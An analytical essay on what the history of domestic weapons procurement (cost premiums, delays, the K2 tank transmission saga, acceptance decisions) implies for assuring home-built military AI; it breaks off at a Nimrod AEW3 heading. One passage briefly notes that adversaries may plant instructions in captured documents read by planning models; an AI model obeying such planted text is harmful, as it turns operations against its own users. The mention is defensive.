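# What the history of domestic weapons production suggests about assuring domestically built military AI

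## What domestic production and assurance mean in defence

A defence ministry that wants an AI model to pick out vehicles in drone footage can buy one from a firm in its own country or from abroad. Governments have faced the same choice over aircraft, warships and tanks for generations, and many have favoured the domestic product even when an import was cheaper or ready sooner. This is called domestic preference, whether it comes from a written rule or a minister's decision, and it now extends to AI. In March 2026 the British government directed its departments to prioritise UK suppliers of AI, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. Three months earlier, the Ministry of Defence had signed a £240.6 million agreement with Palantir Technologies UK, the local subsidiary of an American software company, for data analytics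 to support live operational decisions.

Price and performance matter in choosing between the two models, but so does what the ministry can find out about whether to trust each one. A home-built model may be easier to inspect. It may also be harder for the ministry to reject, because rejection would eliminate jobs and embarrass the people who picked the supplier. The history of weapons programmes is relevant to both points.

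### Degrees of domestic production

A defence ministry can import a weapon, have local factories make a foreign design under licence, design and build one jointly with other countries, or do all the work at home. According to Smith's *Defence Acquisition and Procurement* (2022), imports tend to be cheapest, followed by licensed production and collaboration, while domestic design and production usually costs most.

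These categories overlap. Under a licence, the local factory may make most of the parts. In local assembly, it assembles imported structures and components, as a Welsh factory does for Ajax, a British Army armoured vehicle with Austrian and Spanish origins. Modifications also make the categories harder to separate. Smith gives the example of a Brazilian training aircraft that Britain built under licence in Belfast and the Royal Air Force changed extensively.

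Airbus, Boeing, General Dynamics, Leonardo and Lockheed Martin are among the Ministry of Defence's ten largest suppliers, and all have their headquarters outside Britain. States also disagree about what makes a product national. By Smith's account, the United States insists on production within its borders and limits the role of non-citizens in a foreign firm's American subsidiary. Britain mostly cares where the work happens, and France cares who owns the firm. Palantir's subsidiary would fail the French test but could pass the British one if it did the work in Britain.

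An AI system can be divided even more finely, since its data, weights (the numbers a model learns in training), chips and hosting can each come from a different country. Sovereign military AI, meaning military AI whose development or operation a state controls, is therefore a matter of degree.

### Why states want home supply

Security of supply is the most familiar argument for domestic production. A foreign seller may refuse to resupply in a war, or may raise the price of spares and ammunition once the buyer depends on them. Something close to this happened with AI in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski,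 2026) reports that firms and public bodies in countries allied to the United States lost access without notice and had no redress under their contracts. The models came back on 1 July, but an ally in the middle of an operation could not have counted on that.

States also want to modify, use and resell equipment without asking permission. The United States restricts the re-export of foreign weapons that contain American subsystems, which gives other countries a reason to avoid those subsystems. The Ministry of Defence's internal directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), warns that foreign export controls on data, algorithms and models might stop Britain from maintaining or upgrading an AI system it already runs. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a conceptual paper, adds that a supplier can build limits on use into a model's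 behaviour, change them in an update, or threaten to withdraw the service. Its main example, though, is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Both parties were American, so buying from a domestic supplier had not settled who controlled the model's use.

Some work is too secret to hand to a foreign firm. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Industrial Strategy* (2025) names nuclear deterrence, nuclear submarines and cryptography as fields where all or most of the industry must be in the UK, and accepts varying degrees of national autonomy in combat aircraft, shipbuilding, ground combat systems and munitions. AI is on neither list. The ministry placed it among its "frontier industries", which it chose largely for their potential to raise economic growth. An earlier UK Government scheme put test and evaluation among the capacities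 to keep onshore, which a state can do even if it buys the product abroad.

Dorman, Uttley and Wilkinson (2015), in *A benefit, not a burden*, argue that Britain's defence industry also provides skilled jobs, and that its exports bring influence over other states as well as revenue. They concede that they could not calculate the full benefit. The Ministry of Defence had stopped publishing its defence employment estimates in 2009, and the best replacement came from the industry's own trade body. Smith is more doubtful about exports, because so many governments subsidise their arms firms that a sale can profit the company without clearly benefiting the country.

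Hardly any of this concerns how well a buyer can test what it buys. Freedom to modify is the most relevant part, because the rights and documents that let a ministry change a system also let its testers take it apart.

### From requirement to service

Britain divides the life of a weapon into concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, service and disposal. It still runs AI through this framework, which officials designed for physical platforms, but since April 2026 it has also had a fast-track process meant to put software and AI on contract in three months. The previous average for contracts above £20 million was 6.5 years, according to CSIS.

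A programme starts from a requirement, the written statement of what the system must do. For the drone-footage model, it might be to find nine in ten armoured vehicles in daylight, with no more than one false alarm an hour. The armed forces state what they need, and procurement officials turn it into terms that a contractor can meet. Under Britain's 2025 reforms, a military headquarters sets the problem, and an official called the National Armaments Director works up options with industry. The Director must consider exports and the health of the industrial base from the outset, so industrial aims can shape a requirement before any testing. A requirement can also contain conflicting demands, which can leave testers with a standard that no system can meet. Smith observes that if one group wants an armoured vehicle light enough to transport by air and another wants it well protected, they may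 agree to leave the contradiction in place and hope that technology will resolve it.

Developmental tests check whether the design works while engineers can still change it. The supplier produces most of the evidence, and the programme office, the government team responsible for delivery, decides whether to move on. For machine learning, the Ministry of Defence wants separate data sets for training the model, for the developers' own tests, and for independent verification by a different team. American practice depends heavily on planning documents. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) examines the Pentagon's route for buying software and identifies the programme's Test Strategy as a principal place where assurance needs become tests. Much of the AI-specific content comes from supplementary guidance, outside the core testing rules.

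In an operational test, ordinary users operate the system in conditions close to real use. A model that did well on the developer's images now has to work when the user is tired, the lens is wet and the radio link keeps dropping. The users generate the evidence, but ideally an independent tester designs the trial and writes it up, meaning a body whose budget, careers and reporting line do not depend on the programme's success. Congress created such an office in the Pentagon in 1983, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. These testers advise senior procurement officials and ministers, who normally decide whether to continue, change or cancel a programme.

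Acceptance is narrower, since the acceptance test establishes only whether the product meets the contract. The supplier usually runs the test while the buyer's representatives watch, and the buyer's project team then decides whether to take delivery or pay. A vehicle can pass and still serve its crew badly if the contract left out something they needed. Soldiers also need vehicles to test, so acceptance can come before operational testing. The supplier may then have been paid much of the price by the time they find a serious fault.

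Initial operating capability is a declaration that the first units are ready for operations. The armed service that will use the equipment normally makes this declaration, based on evidence from the programme and the trials. It covers crews, spares and training as well as the equipment itself, and the service may make it even if the equipment still has known faults and restrictions on its use.

For AI, the Ministry of Defence adds a separate approval process with levels based on ethical risk. The individual services and other large organisations within the ministry can approve minor and moderate cases. Major cases go to department-wide committees, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A team that overestimates its safeguards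 therefore also lowers the level of approval required.

### What assurance means

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence others can check, that a system will do what it is required to do and nothing it is forbidden to do. It is not a guarantee. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from the British defence ministry's laboratory, distinguishes evidence about the process (how the developers worked) from evidence about the product (what the finished system did in tests). A sound case normally needs both, along with a serious attempt to make the system fail. Dstl warns that assessors who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a failure would do, how many systems are in use and for how long, so a few systems used for a week need less than thousands used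 for years.

Whether a product is good, whether it has been well tested and whether the buyer knows its faults are separate questions, though people often confuse them. If the drone-footage model finds 97 per cent of vehicles but nobody has measured this, the model is good but the ministry has no assurance. If testers have run it for months over snow, sand and forest and found that it misses half the vehicles, the ministry has excellent evidence that the model is bad and can confidently turn it down. The developer may also have tested the model thoroughly and discovered that camouflage nets defeat it, but left the finding in an internal report, so the commander who relies on the model does not know about the fault.

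Britain's Ministry of Defence requires every model for real-world use to come with a disclosure of its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. Whoever owns the risk must be satisfied with that information before reusing an existing model. The ministry also demands the same confidence in AI from outside as in AI that it develops itself or commissions, so the standard is no lower for a domestic supplier, at least on paper. It admits that this confidence can be harder to achieve than with ordinary software, and that its teams may have to build extra capacity to fill gaps in the evidence. The directive's cover note describes much of the directive as an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

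Assurance is harder for AI models because they have behaviour as well as performance. Testers can measure a truck's speed and range and expect much the same figures a week later. A model's behaviour includes how it handles inputs that nobody listed in advance, some of which an enemy will have designed to mislead it. A language model that helps to plan operations should follow a legitimate order, flag an unlawful one, and ignore instructions that an adversary has planted in a captured document. Testers can learn little about any of this from a good accuracy score. Engineers can usually trace a requirement for conventional software to the code that carries it out, but in machine learning they often can't, as the Ministry of Defence acknowledges. Existing safety certification assumes deterministic systems, as the *White paper* (2026) on moving civilian research into defence points out, and conditions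 in the field can undermine a case based on testing alone. Behaviour can also change after delivery as the data and the adversary change, so earlier test results may no longer describe the system in use.

### Cost premium and cost overrun

A cost premium is the extra price of a domestic product over a comparable import. A cost overrun is the excess of a programme's actual cost over its approved estimate. If an import costs £100 million and the domestic product costs £130 million, as estimated, the buyer pays a 30 per cent premium with no overrun. An imported system can also exceed its estimate without carrying a premium.

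In practice, part of the premium can be recorded as an overrun. Politicians, officers, officials and firms all have reasons to underestimate the cost of a new project, a habit Smith discusses as the "conspiracy of optimism". Suppose ministers compare that £100 million import with a domestic estimate of £110 million, a premium of 10 per cent. If the final bill is £150 million, auditors will record an overrun of 36 per cent, but the premium will have been 50 per cent. The import price may be distorted too, because foreign suppliers often promise to place work in the buying country and charge extra for it.

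Total costs can also be misleading. According to figures Smith cites, the American F-22 fighter programme went from an expected $88 billion for 648 aircraft to $73.7 billion for 184. The total fell by about a sixth, but the cost per aircraft, including development, roughly tripled.

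## Cost, delay and performance in domestic weapons programmes

### Why short production runs cost more

Each F-22 cost so much because the US Air Force had to spread the development cost over far fewer aircraft than planned. Most countries that build their own weapons face small orders from the start, since their forces need only a few dozen or a few hundred of each weapon.

Short runs also give workers less practice. A factory gets faster and wastes less material as it repeats a job, so later units cost less than early ones. Economists describe this with a learning curve:

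C(n) = C(1) × n^b, with b = log2(s)

Here C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, C(1) is the cost of the first, and s is the fraction of the cost that remains each time output doubles. If s is 0.85, each doubling cuts the unit cost by 15 per cent, and b is about −0.234. If the first armoured vehicle costs 10 million, the 100th costs about 3.4 million and the 400th about 2.5 million. Output doubles twice between the 100th and the 400th, so the 400th costs about 72 per cent (0.85 × 0.85) as much as the 100th.

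That value of s is realistic, though slightly high. Brzoska (2024), in *Sources of inefficiency in the procurement of major weapon systems*, gives 10 to 15 per cent per doubling as typical for major Western weapons, and cites an estimate of 15.5 per cent for the American F-35 fighter. The average cost over a whole run falls by roughly the same proportion as the cost of the last unit. A country that builds 100 vehicles while a foreign factory builds 400 would therefore spend about 38 per cent more on each than the factory does, even with equally good workers and equal wages. The formula describes costs, however, so importing may save the country less than this if the foreign seller keeps some of the difference as profit.

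Fixed costs widen the gap. A test campaign that costs 200 million adds 2 million to the cost of each vehicle in a run of 100, but only 500,000 in a run of 400. Halving the campaign would save 1 million per vehicle in the smaller run and 250,000 in the larger one, so a programme office that needs savings has more reason to cut tests when the run is small. A small fleet may need somewhat less evidence than a large one, because fewer vehicles are exposed to failure. But many of the faults testers look for are in the design, which is the same however many vehicles the state buys.

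For AI, nearly all the cost is of this second kind. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so the learning curve hardly applies. A model for one country's armed forces has few users to share the cost of training and testing.

### Estimates of the cost premium

The most detailed estimates are for Australian warships. At the defence department's request, Birkler, Schank and colleagues (2015) at RAND, an American research institute, examined public and proprietary data and surveyed firms in the industry. Their report, *Australia's Naval Shipbuilding Enterprise*, concluded that ships built in Australia cost 30 to 40 per cent more than similar ships built abroad. Australian Defence Magazine's *Shipbuilding report from RAND released* gives a range of 20 to 45 per cent, depending on the type of ship, and notes that the government chose to leave submarines out of the study.

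Birkler and colleagues thought Australia could halve the premium, but only by starting a new large warship every 18 months to two years, using mature designs and making few changes during construction. *Naval deconstruction*, published in The Strategist, the online magazine of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), objects that this pace would require a bigger navy or earlier replacement of its ships, either of which would cost billions. A rough calculation supports the objection. If an imported frigate costs A$1 billion and the premium falls from 35 to 17.5 per cent, Australia saves A$175 million per ship. One extra frigate, bought only to keep the yard busy, would cost A$1.175 billion and cancel the saving on nearly seven others.

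Marcus Hellyer, then an analyst at ASPI, reached a lower figure in 2022. He compared American and Australian shipbuilding and put the cost difference at around 26 per cent, according to the industry news site AuManufacturing, but warned that the data were too thin for firm conclusions. Australian budgets often include training systems, facilities, documentation and a reserve for risk, which foreign figures may leave out. In one hypothetical case, a A$1 billion purchase became a A$3.5 billion programme once he had added all the associated costs. The Strategist's *Understanding the price of military equipment* (2022) recalls that the department's A$50 billion figure for a planned submarine class meant about A$90 billion, mostly because of future inflation.

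Hellyer considered Canada's new frigates the best comparison for Australia's Hunter class, and found that they cost at least as much per ship. This suggests that Australia is not unusually bad at building frigates. But both countries are building the same British design, the Type 26, at home, so the comparison is little help in estimating how much more a domestic ship costs than an imported one. The estimated cost of the Hunter programme had already risen from A$30 billion to A$44.1 billion for nine ships. It has since got worse, and Hellyer (2024) calculates in *The Hunter-class frigate program* that Australia will now get six ships for more than the nine were meant to cost.

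Brzoska lacked the foreign prices needed for a direct comparison with Germany's, so he used a learning curve that assumed a 15 per cent saving for every doubling of output. He examined German programmes worth €62 billion in early 2022, including €15 billion of purely national production. Germany would have paid 15 per cent less for the national part if it could have bought from production runs twice as long, and 23 per cent less from runs three times as long. These savings on the German price correspond to premiums of about 18 and 29 per cent over the cheaper product. They were possible only if suitable equipment was available from longer runs.

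The German government publishes a list of technologies it wants to buy from German sources, including artificial intelligence, armoured vehicles and warships. Brzoska points out that German firms already export armoured vehicles and warships successfully, and suspects that both security concerns and lobbying shaped the list.

Some evidence suggests that a premium can shrink. An Australian witness told Canada's parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that a notional 20 per cent premium on the Anzac frigates had fallen to zero by the last ship. The Anzac programme had the features that RAND recommends, since one yard built ten ships to an established German design for Australia and New Zealand. However, the witness supported local building, and "notional" suggests that nobody had measured the starting premium very precisely. But in Australia's earlier buy-local period, which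 lasted until the early 1980s, premiums were quite high and the policy protected inefficient producers, according to Berkok (2006) in *Studies in Defence Procurement*.

de Nijs (2025), in *Defense Procurement & Acquisition*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, takes a different approach. It scores European states on how strongly they favour domestic procurement and uses regression to relate the scores to indices of equipment value and military readiness. This could show whether states that buy at home tend to have better-equipped forces. It cannot give the premium on a particular weapon, and the states also differ in wealth, size and distance from Russia, all of which affect readiness.

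A medium-sized country that builds its own warship can reasonably expect to pay a premium of 20 to 40 per cent. The evidence for other equipment is much weaker.

### Delay

Australia also has unusually good records of delay. For years the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reviewed the country's largest defence purchases and compared the date the government originally approved for full operational service with the actual or expected date. It sorted purchases into off-the-shelf equipment, off-the-shelf equipment modified for Australia, and developmental equipment, meaning new designs or major new systems.

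Among the 33 projects with an approved date that had left the review by June 2021, off-the-shelf projects were on average 13 months late, modified ones 38 months and developmental ones 96 months, according to ANAO's *2020–21 Major Projects Report*. Earlier editions had the same pattern. The Strategist's *The auditor's latest view of defence acquisition* put schedule overruns for the three groups at 7.4, 34 and 60.4 per cent, with little cost overrun in any of them. The Strategist's *Graph of the week* reports that developmental projects in the 2012–13 data took on average 92 per cent longer than planned, and that each overran by at least 40 per cent.

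The categories depend on officials' judgement, which can be wrong. Australia first classed its MRH90 helicopter, a European design, as off-the-shelf, but the design was much less mature than the buyers had believed. ADBR, a defence magazine, reports that the auditors considered the helicopter misclassified, and by then the project was 89 months late.

More recent figures are harder to use. ANAO's *2024–25 Major Projects Report* gives an average delay of 21 months, but the Department of Defence withheld information on 19 of the 21 projects. It also reset the target dates of some projects, which erased their recorded delay. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee cancelled the report, although the auditor has begun work on what looks like a replacement, according to The Strategist's *Australia's national auditor moves to keep Defence acquisition accountable*.

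These figures don't separate domestic products from imports, but Brzoska's German data do. On average, national programmes ran about three years late, while direct foreign purchases arrived roughly on time. Cost overruns averaged 16 per cent for national programmes and 12 per cent for foreign purchases. Those averages give a small satellite project the same weight as a frigate, and weighting projects by cost raises the national figure to about 23 per cent while the foreign one stays at 12. But the foreign group contains only two purchases, a transport aircraft and a helicopter, and Brzoska thinks they did well because the factories were already producing them when parliament approved the money. Joint projects with other European countries did worse than national ones on both delay and cost.

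### Collins, Arjun and the K9

In 1987 Australia ordered six Collins-class submarines for about A$3.9 billion. The Swedish firm Kockums enlarged one of its designs to give them a much longer range, and a new yard in Adelaide did most of the building. The final bill was around A$5 billion, though much of the increase was inflation. The boats arrived between 21 and 41 months late.

Performance was the bigger problem. In 1999 an official review by Malcolm McIntosh and John Prescott found that the submarines could not perform at the level required for military operations. They were too noisy at speed, and their diesel engines kept failing. The combat system, the software and displays that turn sonar data into a picture for the crew, also did not work properly. The navy eventually replaced it with an American one. According to ANAO, the replacement project finished 107 months late and a separate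 reliability programme 108 months late. A later review found that the submarines were available for service about half as often as comparable foreign boats, although availability improved greatly in the following years.

Australian industry was only partly to blame for these problems. A consortium led by an American company supplied the troublesome combat system, the diesels were Swedish, and some of the worst welding was in hull sections that Kockums made in Sweden. No foreign yard had a conventional submarine with the required range ready for sale, so Australia would have had to buy a new design wherever it placed the order.

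India's government approved the Arjun tank project in 1974 with a budget of 155 million rupees. By the mid-1990s it had spent about 3 billion, nearly twenty times as much, though inflation accounts for part of the increase. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reported in 1998 that the pre-production tanks still did not meet the army's requirement, with gun accuracy and reliability among the weaknesses. The army received its first production tanks in 2004, thirty years after the project was approved.

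The army added to the delay by changing its requirements, and the tank grew to more than 58 tonnes. Indian engineers also failed to produce the engine they had planned, so the Arjun runs on a German one, and imports made up more than half of the early tanks' value. India had wanted independence from foreign suppliers, but in 2001 it ordered 310 Russian T-90 tanks to fill the gap. The Arjun later improved. The army tested it against the T-90 in 2010, the Indian press reported that it had done well, and the army soon ordered 124 more Arjuns.

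South Korea began developing the K9 self-propelled howitzer, an armoured vehicle with a long-range gun, in 1989 and brought it into service in 1999. The South Korean army has bought more than 1,000. Turkey, Poland, India, Finland, Norway, Estonia, Australia, Egypt and Romania have bought the K9 or vehicles that use its technology.

South Korea had built American howitzers under licence before the K9, and India had built British tanks under licence before the Arjun, so experience of licensed production does not explain the difference. Two other things seem more important. South Korea used a German engine and an American transmission design from early on, and concentrated its own effort on the gun, turret and hull. It also bought enough howitzers for the manufacturer to learn from building them and for early faults to show up in service. A howitzer is probably also easier to design than a tank,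 and South Korean industry later struggled for years with a transmission for its K2 tank.

Exports gave South Korea additional evidence of how well its weapons worked. Norway, which had no South Korean jobs to protect, put the K9 through winter trials against German, French and Swiss competitors before ordering it. But export success doesn't prove that a weapon is free of faults. When North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong island in 2010, only three of the six K9s there could return fire at first. Of the other three, enemy shells had damaged two, and a round had jammed in one during an earlier exercise.

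### How much is due to novelty?

Imports look better in these histories than they are. Australia's C-17 transport aircraft had no recorded delay, but the Pentagon had nearly ended production of the C-17 in the early 1990s because of overruns and technical faults. American taxpayers had already paid to fix those faults by the time Australia ordered its aircraft in 2006.

A fairer test is to compare domestic and foreign work on equipment of similar novelty. The delay figures in this table are from ANAO, and the third column adds the location of the main work.

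| Project | ANAO category | Main work | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-17 transport aircraft | Off-the-shelf | United States | 0 |
| Seahawk naval helicopter | Off-the-shelf | United States | 0 |
| Amphibious ships | Modified | Hulls in Spain, completion in Australia | 37 |
| Air warfare destroyers | Modified | Australia, to a Spanish design | 37 |
| Tiger attack helicopter | Modified | European design, mostly assembled in Australia | 82 |
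| Tanker aircraft | Developmental | Spanish-led, most conversions in Australia | 64 |
| Wedgetail radar aircraft | Developmental | American-led, most conversions in Australia | 77 |
| Anzac frigate missile defence, second phase | Developmental | Australia | 75 |
| Older frigate upgrade | Developmental | Australia | 132 |
| High-frequency radio network | Developmental | Australia | 136 |

The two ship projects are the closest to a fair comparison. The government approved both in 2007, and the same Spanish company designed both. Both were 37 months late, even though Australia built the destroyers and Spain built the hulls of the other ships. The destroyers needed an extra A$1.2 billion, but they are also much more complicated ships.

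Among the developmental projects, the two foreign-led ones were 64 and 77 months late, and the three Australian-led ones were 114 months late on average. Domestic work may add to delays, but five projects are far too few to establish this, and even the foreign-led ones involved a lot of work in Australia. Domestic production alone also cannot explain why the foreign-led projects were more than five years late. ANAO (2024) likewise attributes the Hunter frigates' delay partly to the immaturity of the British design, along with the pandemic and other causes.

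I think novelty explains most of the delay, while the cost premium depends more on where the work is done and how much is built. RAND compared ships of similar types, so novelty should explain less of the 30 to 40 per cent premium it found. However, the effects of novelty can't simply be excluded when judging domestic preference, because the preference often creates the novelty. A government that insists on its own design gets a new one, with all its faults still to find. Building a mature foreign design locally, as Australia did with the Anzac frigates, avoids much of that risk, and the extra cost comes mainly from the shorter production run. A defence ministry has a similar choice in AI between training its own model and adapting an existing open-weight one.

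Publicity also distorts the comparison. Auditors and journalists write far more about programmes like the Arjun, or Britain's cancelled Nimrod AEW3 radar aircraft, than about programmes that deliver on time. Australia's Bushmaster armoured vehicle, built in Bendigo, was only one month late in ANAO's data, but few people outside Australia have read about its schedule. Nobody has assembled a complete list of domestic and imported programmes with comparable requirements, so there is no reliable failure rate for either.

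### The case for paying more

Defenders of domestic production accept that it costs more, but argue that the price comparison leaves out the tax that domestic workers and firms pay back to the state. If a vehicle costs 130 million at home and 100 million abroad, and 30 per cent of domestic spending returns to the treasury, the net cost of the domestic vehicle is 91 million, less than the import.

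The calculation only works if those workers would otherwise have been idle, because in other jobs they would have paid tax too. Birkler and colleagues found that shipbuilding may help where a region has spare labour, but that the wider benefits were unclear. The tax also goes to the treasury, so a defence ministry with 1.3 billion to spend still gets ten vehicles instead of thirteen. This matters less to a government that wants the jobs for their own sake, as Australia's does. Its shipbuilding plan includes economic growth and employment among its official aims, according to ANAO's *Naval Construction Programs*.

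Wartime supply is a stronger argument for domestic production, and peacetime prices do not reflect it. The Australian chapter in Berkok's volume explains that Australian policy once treated domestic industry as a fourth arm of defence, which would insure the country by producing spares and repairing battle damage if allies could not help. The Strategist's *Naval shipbuilding* similarly argues that the debate concentrates on construction costs and neglects the ability to keep a fleet fighting. A state may reasonably pay a 30 per cent premium for this insurance, but it should check that domestic production actually provides it. India built the Arjun tank itself but still depended on foreign suppliers for parts. A country can also often repair and supply an imported weapon at home if it buys the tools, data and stocks.

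Britain offers good evidence for the argument about skills. Many experienced designers and builders left during the long gap it allowed between its Vanguard and Astute submarines. The first Astute was years late, and the yard had to bring in engineers from the American submarine builder Electric Boat. Retained skills can also help with testing, since people who have designed a submarine know where to look for faults. Australian scientists worked with the US Navy to diagnose the noise from the Collins boats. But when Australia sent a propeller to the United States for examination, Kockums objected that the design was its property, and the dispute went to court. Australia's right to have the submarines tested was therefore open to dispute, even though they were built in Adelaide.

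## Acceptance standards and the cost of rejecting a domestic supplier

Even a ministry with every right to test a product must decide whether to reject it, send it back for repair or accept it with the fault if it fails. The decision depends on how much harm the fault could do and how much rejection would cost. A preference for domestic suppliers mostly affects the cost of rejection.

### How the cost of rejection changes the decision

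Suppose a ministry has ordered 100 armoured vehicles, and a test leaves its engineers thinking there is a 30 per cent chance of a serious design fault in the transmission. If the ministry accepts the vehicles and the fault is real, it will lose 400 million through repairs, idle vehicles and harm to crews. It should reject the vehicles if

p × L > R

Here p is the probability of the fault after the test, L is the loss if the ministry accepts a faulty product, and R is the cost of rejecting it. The expected loss, p × L, is 120 million wherever the vehicles come from. If they are imported, the ministry can switch to another foreign supplier and lose about six months. If the rules permit only one domestic supplier, the ministry has to wait for a redesign, and the government will also count in R the jobs and exports that depend on the contract.

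| Illustrative costs, in millions | Imported vehicle | Domestic vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 60 | 140 |
| Lost jobs | 0 | 40 |
| Lost exports | 0 | 60 |
| Total cost of rejection | 60 | 240 |
| Expected loss from accepting | 120 | 120 |
| Decision | Reject | Accept |

The test result is the same in both columns. The ministry would reject the import if the probability of a fault were above 15 per cent (60 divided by 400), but it would reject the domestic vehicle only above 60 per cent. This difference can arise without anyone falsifying a result or lowering a written standard.

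A high cost of rejection also makes further testing less useful. Suppose the worst result of another test would raise the engineers' estimate to 50 per cent. The ministry would still accept the domestic vehicle, so it has little reason to pay for the test unless the results would help with repairs. With the import, a good result could bring the estimate below 15 per cent and lead the ministry to accept it.

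The formula treats the buyer as one person who weighs all the consequences together, but no government works that way. A minister hears about a factory closure within days, while crews may take years to discover a bad transmission. If officials count the lost jobs in full and the harm to crews only in part, they will accept more faults than the formula justifies.

### The K2 tank's transmission

The South Korean government first planned to use a foreign powerpack, a combined engine and transmission, in its K2 tank, but in 2005 it set aside 96.4 billion won to develop its own. The journalist Yang reports in *Will the 'Heart of the K2 Tank' Be Replaced* that a German powerpack passed its evaluation in 2007 and 2008, while the Korean one showed 124 defects in tests that began in 2009. According to Army Technology, the state's arms procurement agency, the Defense Acquisition Program Administration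 (DAPA), said it would import German engines if the Korean powerpack missed a deadline. The first 100 tanks entered service with German powerpacks.

The second batch of K2 tanks, 106 ordered in December 2014, was meant to have a Korean engine and a transmission from the Korean firm now called SNT Dynamics. The transmission first had to run for 320 hours without a defect on a dynamometer, a test bench that loads it much as a moving tank would. It failed six times (Defense News, *South Korea's K2 tank to run on German transmission*, 2018). *A Study on the Localization of Engine and Transmission* (Yang and Choi, 2021) describes the same defect recurring through five inspections in the first half of 2016, and a run that stopped after 237 hours. In February 2018 DAPA gave up on the Korean transmission and combined the Korean engine with one from the German firm Renk. By then production was about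 three years and five months late.

One failed run would have been weak evidence against the transmission. If faults occur at a constant average rate, the chance that a transmission survives t hours is e^(−t/m), where m is the average time between failures. A transmission that averages 320 hours between failures would pass a 320-hour test 37 per cent of the time, but it would fail six times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. One that averages 1,000 hours would fail all six runs about once in 2,400 sets of six. These figures are rough because real transmissions wear out and SNT made repairs between runs, but bad luck is still an unlikely explanation for six failures.

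SNT argued that the defects were not serious, but DAPA's rules gave neither side a way to settle the point. The standard allowed no defects, but Aju Daily reports that it never defined the term. In July 2020 DAPA added a definition, quoted in Yang's *K2 Tank to Be Equipped with 'Domestic Heart'*, under which a defect meant that the transmission could no longer shift, steer or brake, or that its performance had fallen so far that the test could not continue. A transmission that still worked despite a cracked part could have failed the test under the old wording but not under the new one.

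DAPA denied that it had eased the standard, and another change did make it stricter. After a failure, inspectors now had to stop testing until they knew the cause, and start again from the first item if the repair affected performance. SNT opposed the revision, complaining that it was tougher than the rules for imported transmissions. An undefined standard needed fixing. But Janes reported that DAPA was promising a "reasonable revision of standards" while also committing itself to a Korean transmission for the third batch, so it was rewriting the test when it already wanted the Korean transmission to pass.

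Even under the new definition, the third batch did not use SNT's transmission. SNT reportedly took no part in the tests, and in November 2020 DAPA kept the German transmission for about 50 more tanks. According to Yang's *Additional Production of K2 Tanks*, the tank's manufacturer, Hyundai Rotem, later ended its contract with SNT, and SNT paid Hyundai Rotem more than 20 billion won in compensation.

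In June 2023, before the durability test, a DAPA spokesperson said the agency planned to use SNT's transmission for the fourth batch, according to Janes (2023). The test ran from April to July 2024 and ended early because of a faulty blade in the braking system.

Press reports disagree about the standard the transmission had to meet. Yang's *K2 Tank Equipped with 'Domestic Heart' for the First Time* gives it as 306 hours and 9,200 km, and says the transmission fell short by 14 hours and 400 km. Son's *150 new K2 tanks to feature domestically produced power packs* (2024) gives it as 320 hours, equivalent to 9,600 km, and says the run stopped after 306 hours. The accounts agree if the transmission achieved Yang's 306 hours and 9,200 km, since adding the shortfall gives 320 hours and 9,600 km. A standard of 9,600 km in 320 hours implies an average speed of 30 km/h, so the earlier 237-hour run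 was equivalent to about 7,100 km.

A fault that affects braking and stops the test seems to be a defect even under the 2020 definition. DAPA nevertheless approved the transmission in October 2024 for about 150 tanks. In return, SNT offered five free spare transmissions, a support centre with specialist staff, one or two more years of warranty, and free replacement of defective parts for life. According to Yang's *K2 Tank to Be Fitted with a Domestic Heart Starting This Year*, the military agreed with exports in mind. Germany had to approve every export of a K2 with a German transmission, and South Korean officials thought it might refuse exports to the Middle East. The German transmission was also expensive.

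The transmission was now 14 hours short, compared with 83 in 2018, and a fault at 9,200 km would come near the end of the tank's planned life of 9,600 km. Rejecting the transmission had also become more expensive because South Korea was selling more tanks abroad. As with the K9, an export customer provided some outside evidence. Defence24's *Korean power pack for the K2 tank* notes that Turkey tested the Korean powerpack in 2022 and ordered it for its Altay tank the next year. However, German restrictions on arms sales had left Turkey with few other suppliers.

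SNT's offer of spares and a warranty addresses the cost of a broken transmission better than the danger to the crew. Five spares may be enough for 150 tanks if the transmissions fail at different times. But if the blade has a design weakness, many tanks could need a new transmission at about the same mileage. A warranty also does little to protect a crew whose brakes fail. And a single run cannot show whether 306 hours is typical.

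### Did the German powerpack have an easier test?

The Korean powerpack's defenders say that it faced harsher tests than the German one. According to Yang, testers evaluated the German powerpack as new, but used Korean prototypes that had already covered 3,326 km for the operational test and more than 9,643 km, which exceeds the tank's planned life, for the developmental test. Only the Korean powerpack had to run continuously for eight hours, and its engine failed during that test.

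South Korea's state auditor supported part of this complaint. In 2012 it found that the German powerpack was defective and that the procurement agency had not tested it thoroughly or fairly, according to The Korea Times' *German key part for Korean battle tank has flaws* (2012). An import can therefore also benefit from being hard to reject. The Korean powerpack was still failing, so the first tanks could enter service only with the German one.

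However, the worn prototypes cannot explain the later failures, which occurred in bench inspections of the first production transmissions, after the development programme had ended. SNT's reliability as a source is also questionable. Yang and Choi describe a controversy over claims that in August 2012 SNT changed the transmission's control software during testing without the test manager's approval, and then gave a false explanation. Testers who don't know about such a change cannot tell which version of the software their results apply to.

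The unequal tests were a good reason to test the German transmission harder. The mixed powerpack qualified in 2019 after a cold start at minus 32°C and a 3,200 km drive. That was a third of the distance in SNT's durability test, though the drive was in a complete tank. The difference in testing did not make the Korean transmission more durable. DAPA could have settled much of the argument by running both transmissions for 320 hours on the same bench.

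### Nimrod AEW3

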